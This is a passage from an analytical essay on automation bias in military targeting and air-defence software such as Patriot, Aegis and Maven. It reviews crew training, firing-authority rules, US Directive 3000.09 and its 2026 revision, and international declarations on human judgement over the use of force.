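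Correcting a fault is better than displaying it, because the crew then has nothing to notice or interpret. The IFF problem affected many ships, which also supports the decision to treat it as more than one crew's mistake. But TWZ's account of the briefing mentions no test of the corrected software and no new indicator of IFF health. The next fault will probably be a different one, and without such an indicator another watch team could be just as unaware of it. The total cost does not help to judge the repair either, because the Navy did not give a cost for each fault or estimate how many mistaken attacks it expected to prevent.

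The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that U.S. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven after the Minab strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts decide whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more publicly available information about civilian activity and tightened its reviews of planned targets before a strike.

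This would have saved the school only if Maven could have compared the database with a recent image or with the analyst's note, which The Decoder reports was in an unconnected tool. Rereading the same database would have turned up the same naval facility. The added public information is therefore the most promising of the changes, because it may contain evidence that the military's records lack.

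Maven still can't correct an outdated entry in the military's main intelligence databases. If it flags a school that a database lists as a naval base, a person has to update the record, or the error will remain for the next planner and any other system that uses the record. Some defence officials and outside experts told Bloomberg they still feared deadly mistakes from old or incorrect intelligence.

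No published figures show how well the new checks work. The important figures would be the share of wrong targets that Maven flags and the number of correct targets it flags by mistake. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the software flags 8 of those and 5% of the rest. Analysts would receive about 58 flags, 50 of them false. Checking them at half an hour each would take 29 hours, which is reasonable for a team preparing for weeks but difficult on the first day of a war. Officers in a hurry might come to dismiss the flags, and they might also stop looking at the 942 unflagged targets, two of which would be wrong.

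### Remedies that get in each other's way

Adopting every remedy would create new problems, most obviously a shortage of time. Suppose an operator takes 20 seconds to judge a track without help and another 10 to read the evidence. He would use 30 of the 380 seconds available against the aircraft in the earlier example, but 30 of 47 against one ballistic missile. Ten missiles at once would require 300 seconds of work in the same 47 seconds.

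Mode and health displays are more useful against missiles because crews can read them before an attack. A crew that learns IFF is failing can request a list of friendly flights or change the mode long before a track appears. The slower remedies suit aircraft and planned strikes, where the crew or staff usually has time for them. But the software applies this distinction using its own classification, so it would have allowed a slow check for the Tornado only if it had classified the jet as an aircraft.

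Extra indicators also compete for attention. Hawley and colleagues point out that automation tends to add components, which gives operators more status indicators to watch even as they have less to do. If each of 20 indicators gives a false alert once every 40 hours, a crew will see four in an eight-hour shift. With 200 indicators, the crew will see 40, or one every 12 minutes, and may silence the alerts, as the operator on Stark reportedly did. Officers in the TADMUS test found the text list of alerts especially hard to use. The revised design put an alert button on the summary of each important track and showed each alert's age instead of the time it occurred.

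Better screens may weaken crew members' habit of checking one another. The TADMUS prototype reduced talk, which would have been useful on Vincennes, where a false altitude spread by voice. But colleagues can also correct errors by speaking, and Hawley and colleagues warn that crews who rarely need to talk may coordinate badly when they have to. The test results are somewhat reassuring, because officers with the prototype talked less without changing who spoke to whom. They were also somewhat more likely to question an ambiguous order, although that difference was not statistically significant.

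Explanations can conflict with asking operators to judge for themselves first, because an explanation shown too early reveals the software's answer. Designers can avoid this by showing the raw evidence, then asking for a judgement, and only then giving the software's reasons. Other conflicts are harder to foresee and would need testing. Five remedies, each present or absent, make 32 combinations, which equals the total number of runs in the TADMUS experiment. Researchers could therefore start with the pairs most likely to clash, for example by testing adaptive automation with and without a clear mode display, and measure both mistaken attacks and missed threats.

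## Remedies in crews, command and rules

A display can show that IFF is failing, but the operator needs training and experience to know what this means for the track in front of him. Whether he can act on that knowledge depends on his service's doctrine, who has the authority to fire, and the rules that governments set for such weapons.

### Practice on cases where the machine is wrong

*Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) advises the commanders who train Patriot crews. It distinguishes routine expertise, which is enough when a situation is what it seems, from adaptive expertise, which lets a crew notice that a situation no longer fits the routine and work out what to do. Drills build routine expertise, but the situations that led to the two shootdowns in 2003 required adaptive expertise.

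Hawley and Mares rely on research by the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that experts under time pressure usually recognise a pattern, recall what worked before, and imagine how that would turn out this time, rather than listing and comparing options. An operator who has only seen correct "hostile" labels has learned only to fire in response to them.

The Defense Science Board recommended training crews with confusing scenarios that include "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and Mares agree, but warn that repeating the anomalies of 2003 is not enough, because the next ones will be different. They also say that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, since trainees recognise and start to game it. Instructors should explain right after each scenario why each decision was right or wrong.

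Trainers also have to decide how often the software should be wrong during training. Suppose a crew practises 500 engagements. If the software errs once in 500, as it might in service, the crew will see about one error. If it errs half the time, they will see about 250 but may learn to distrust everything it reports. An error rate of 5% would give them about 25 examples, and the trainers could tell them that real errors are much rarer. The best rate is unknown and probably depends on how hard the errors are to spot.

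The evidence for this training comes more from theory and the accidents than from trials. In their review of experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. This finding is stronger evidence against short courses than against years of practice, which laboratory experiments cannot provide.

Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including operators, trainers and evaluators, for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019). The soldiers ranked eight problems by how much harm each could do to a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, with an average of 6.9. Automation bias ranked second to last, with an average of 3.0.

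Most of the soldiers said their training had stressed the consequences of automation bias so heavily that they would not simply accept the system's firing recommendations. The training may have worked, but people who defer to a machine without noticing would also rank the problem low. Warrant officers, the Army's technical specialists, were more worried about automation bias than the other soldiers.

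The two rankings are also connected, because an operator who does not know how a fault affects the radar has no reason to doubt its tracks and may accept a wrong label. The existing training mostly taught and tested procedures. Drzymala and colleagues therefore recommend teaching operators why the system behaves as it does. They also want evaluators to score crews on how well they supervise the system, as well as on whether they destroy the missile and spare the friendly aircraft.

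Vigilance is harder to teach, because Patriot operators typically work 12 to 24 hours at a time on deployment but seldom monitor a screen for that long in training. Most therefore first experience a long, quiet watch on deployment, when a mistake could kill someone.

### Time in the job

Hawley and Mares cite Donald Norman's rule of thumb that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity. They compare this with the certification programme of one Patriot battalion, which they otherwise praise. Soldiers had to qualify in basic skills within 90 days of joining the unit, as part of a crew within 180 days, and at the most advanced level within 270 days.

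working hours in 270 days = 270 ÷ 7 × 40 ≈ 1,540

That is less than a third of 5,000 hours, even if the soldiers did nothing but train. Time at the Army's school also counts, but soldiers would need almost 3,500 hours there to make up the difference. People in Patriot units told the researchers that the 180-day certificate was a "learners permit".

Israel required at least 31 months of training and unit experience before fully certifying an officer to control a Patriot battery's fire. American air traffic controllers needed 28 to 40 months. These figures show that other organisations thought such work took longer to learn, but not that their people made fewer mistakes. American Patriot crews also kept gaining experience after certification.

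How long people stay matters as much as how fast they learn.

share of a posting spent competent = (length of posting − time to become competent) ÷ length of posting

If soldiers take 24 months to become competent, they are competent for a third of a 36-month posting and 60% of a 60-month one. If the two people at a battery's consoles arrive at unrelated times, both will be competent only 11% of the time with the shorter postings and 36% with the longer ones. The operators whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed averaged 2.9 years' experience with Patriot.

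Longer postings would require changes to the Army's personnel system, but teamwork training may partly substitute for them. Hawley and Mares cite research on Army helicopter and aeroplane crews that found this training worked about as well as keeping crews together. But teamwork training cannot replace individual skill, and a well-coordinated crew may still agree on a wrong label.

### What the Army and Navy changed

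In 2017 Hawley credited the Army with several improvements since 2003. He thought the most important was its acceptance that Patriot is not always right. The Army also added oversight of engagement decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught operators to query the system to check its classifications. But a query helps only if it brings new evidence, and the IFF query before the Tornado shootdown brought none.

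Hawley also reported that the Army still had not substantially lengthened training, and had mostly added material to old courses instead of adopting the new methods its researchers recommended. He wrote that crews still left their posts before they became truly proficient. The 2019 interviews partly support this, since soldiers said they had taught themselves much of what they knew about the system, often while deployed. Both accounts are now several years old, so the Army may have done more since.

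The Navy's response to the Gettysburg shootdown is harder to assess. A Navy officer told reporters about 15 initiatives led by the service's centre for surface-warfare training and tactics, but TWZ's account of the briefing does not identify them. The number of initiatives does not show that crews improved.

The investigation suggests that the initiatives should get watch teams to tell the next watch about known faults, sailors to challenge doubtful identifications, and cruisers to practise with their carriers for long enough to correct problems. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), one official in the strike group had wanted a joint exercise longer than two days. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, advised the Navy to send the report to dozens of units and commands. Sharing findings this way takes little effort, and it would have helped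 the Patriot units in Iraq that did not tell each other about false tracks.

### Two doctrines for similar weapons

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University study, argues that the Army and Navy used much the same automation in opposite ways.

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Setting that fires unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special |
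| Setting that leaves the shot to a person | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM |
| Preferred use | Automatic by default, in 2002 guidance | Decisions by the crew |
| Who identifies a track | Two people at the battery's consoles | Several officers and sailors |
| Emphasis in training | Drills, fast reactions and trust in the system | Warnings that equipment may fail |

They conclude that the Army built in a bias towards the system and the Navy a bias towards the human, and that neither approach eliminates accidents. Their example of a Navy failure is the Vincennes, but they repeat the claim that Aegis identified the airliner as civilian, which the Navy's own inquiry does not support.

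Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets the month after the study appeared. According to Breaking Defense (2025), investigators found that people throughout the chain of command had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The study would have led us to expect such overreliance from a Patriot crew. The Navy's larger teams and preference for human decisions did not prevent it, partly because nobody had told the people on watch that the IFF system was broken.

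Scepticism about equipment might not have been enough either. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warns that IFF may be malfunctioning and advises sending aircraft to look at a contact that does not reply. But the manual also says that if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A crew that doubted its IFF could therefore follow this advice and still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

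Whether the advice is sensible depends on what else protects the ship. In the earlier example, IFF failed completely, so neither the ten friendly jets nor the one missile replied. If each jet carries two people, a crew that fires at all eleven tracks could kill 20 aircrew. If the crew holds fire and the missile gets through, it might kill 37 sailors, as many as died on Stark.

chance of a hit at which the two choices cost equally many lives = 20 ÷ 37 ≈ 54%

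If other ships and short-range guns would probably stop the missile, holding fire results in fewer deaths. A commander who has thought about this before the attack can take it into account, which would not be possible under a fixed instruction to assume the worst.

The contrast between the services accurately describes their written guidance but explains their accidents much less well. Their crews' work also differed, since Patriot crews in Iraq were watching mainly for ballistic missiles, while Navy crews work with a carrier's aircraft every day. The comparison also rests on only two shootdowns of aircraft by each service, with no count of the encounters in which crews made the right decision.

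### Who may fire

After the second shootdown in 2003, commanders stopped relying on Patriot crews' judgement. Hawley reports that the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units' operations, withdrew the units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. A unit could engage only when the Air Force specifically authorised it.

This had one clear advantage, since an Air Force controller is likely to know where friendly aircraft are and his approval can add evidence that a battery lacks.

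The authorisation rule left crews less time to launch. Suppose authorisation takes 60 seconds. In the earlier example, a crew had 380 seconds to launch at an aircraft first tracked at 100 kilometres, so it would still have 320. Against a ballistic missile at the same distance, it had only 47 seconds, so permission would arrive after the last chance to fire. Hawley says the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight.

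Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending, so this drawback harmed nobody. The lack of further shootdowns does not show that the rule worked well, because Patriot units launched nothing for the rest of the invasion. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions still applied.

Commanders could withdraw firing authority more selectively, for example by letting batteries fire at ballistic missiles but requiring approval for everything else. Under that rule, the battery would have needed approval to fire at the Tornado, which the software misclassified as an anti-radiation missile. The rule would not have saved the F/A-18, because the battery crew thought they were firing at a ballistic missile.

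### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Pentagon's January 2023 revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

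The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve every shot. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the directive's semi-autonomous weapons as having a person in the loop and its operator-supervised autonomous weapons as having one on the loop. The directive also allows for weapons that select and engage targets without further human input.

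Several provisions concern the problems that crews have had:

- **Interfaces.** Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures for turning functions on and off.
- **Training.** The services must certify that operators know what the system can do and how to use it, and must review their training and doctrine periodically.
- **Testing.** Developers must test the system in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. It must keep to the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator.

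A system can meet these sensible requirements and still mislead its crew. A screen that showed the tactical director only the mode and launcher status in 2003 would arguably have met the first requirement. The directive was also in force when Gettysburg fired at the two jets, although much of Aegis long predates it.

The central phrase is vague as well. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticises the Pentagon for carrying it over from 2012 without clarifying it. The U.S. government has defended "appropriate" as a flexible word because different weapons and situations call for different amounts of judgement. This flexibility is reasonable, since a rule suited to planned strikes could make a missile defence unusable, but it also makes the standard hard to fail.

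Hawley's experience of an older requirement supports the critics. He writes that air-defence systems had to remain under "positive human control", that nobody clearly defined the term, and that officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the console was enough to meet the requirement. The law he cites covers defences that hit ballistic missiles soon after launch, so it may never have applied to Patriot, but his observation about how officials interpret such phrases does not depend on it.

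A measurable standard would be harder to meet through paperwork alone. Testers could plant wrong labels in realistic exercises and require crews to catch a certain share of them. They would need many trials to estimate the crews' true catch rate precisely. If crews caught 27 of 30 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 73% to 98%.

The directive also exempts some weapons from one of its strongest checks, a review by senior officials before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against fast or massed attacks are exempt if they target equipment and not people. Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 revision extended the exemption to systems that protect unmanned vehicles. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements.

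### Why targeting software falls outside it

The Department of Defense directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It may therefore cover the missile that hits a building, but not the software, such as Maven, that recommended the building as a target.

This leaves a gap where automation bias is a serious risk. The directive's rules on interfaces, training and testing would be just as useful to an analyst reviewing hundreds of targets as to a missile crew. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the AI-enabled "kill chain", including software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as a weapon system itself.

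A broader definition of a weapon would be hard to limit. The outdated entry that probably led to the Minab strike was in an intelligence database, which few people would call a weapon. A definition that covered every program contributing to a strike might include mapping and weather software. The Pentagon could instead keep the definition narrow and apply the same three requirements to any software that nominates or ranks targets.

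### International texts

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI generally, including decision-support systems. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Draft texts from a UN group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons also address automation bias. Neither the declaration nor the drafts are legally binding.

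Both therefore name the problem more directly than a general call for human judgement does, but neither can make the training work.

Governments also disagree about the basic standard. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the UN group in September 2025. British policy refers to "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles refer to appropriate judgement and care and clear human responsibility. A state could accept any of these phrases and still let an operator approve a target in 20 seconds. Bode and Watts's proposal is stricter because it would require that operators can actually scrutinise the system's choices.

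### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. The provisions described above come from the 2023 version.

An annual review could be useful, because software changes much faster than the directive has. But officials might weaken the testing requirements to field weapons sooner. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Hegseth what would reduce the risks if the revision compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. He also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, according to his U.S. Senate office. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that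 he objected to the "compressed" timetable.

Congress may put part of the policy into law, which the Pentagon could not then rewrite by itself. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports on a Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase would be no more precise in law than it is in the policy. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision by Senator Mark Kelly to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

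### What the person is for

Some people want a stronger role for human judgement, including Ramos (2026), a former member of a U.S. Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan and author of *We Shot the Wrong People*. As the title suggests, soldiers also misidentify targets without machines, but the argument for human judgement only requires that people sometimes notice what the software cannot, as Petrov did.

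Others, including Hawley, want less human involvement when a mass missile attack would overwhelm the operators. The directive exempts defences against fast or massed attacks for a similar reason.

Another objection is that a human approver can make a dangerous system look safe. Hawley considers it unreasonable in many respects to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that a human in the loop cannot prevent all accidents. If officials count the approver as a safeguard, they may spend less on testing the software or deploy it where they would not trust it alone.

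Hawley holds versions of all these views, which conflict less than they seem to. He wants skilled people to decide when they have time and evidence, and the machine to act when they do not. He objects to treating untrained or hurried operators as if they were exercising judgement. Much of the public dispute is similarly between people thinking of different engagements, such as a planned strike on a building and a volley of ballistic missiles.

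The main disagreement is about cases like the Tornado shootdown, in which the software reports a fast missile while many friendly aircraft are flying nearby. The crew has too little time to investigate, but the machine is not reliable enough to act alone. Requiring the crew to approve each shot adds little protection unless someone can give them independent evidence within seconds.

In such cases, a commander can exercise judgement earlier, before any track appears. He can decide where automatic fire is allowed, tighten the classification criteria to fit the known threat, and keep friendly flights out of the area. He usually has hours for these decisions and can consult people who know the airspace. But he has to predict the conditions correctly, and someone has to tell him when they change. The commanders in Iraq who put launchers on standby were also acting early to try to prevent a mistaken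 attack.
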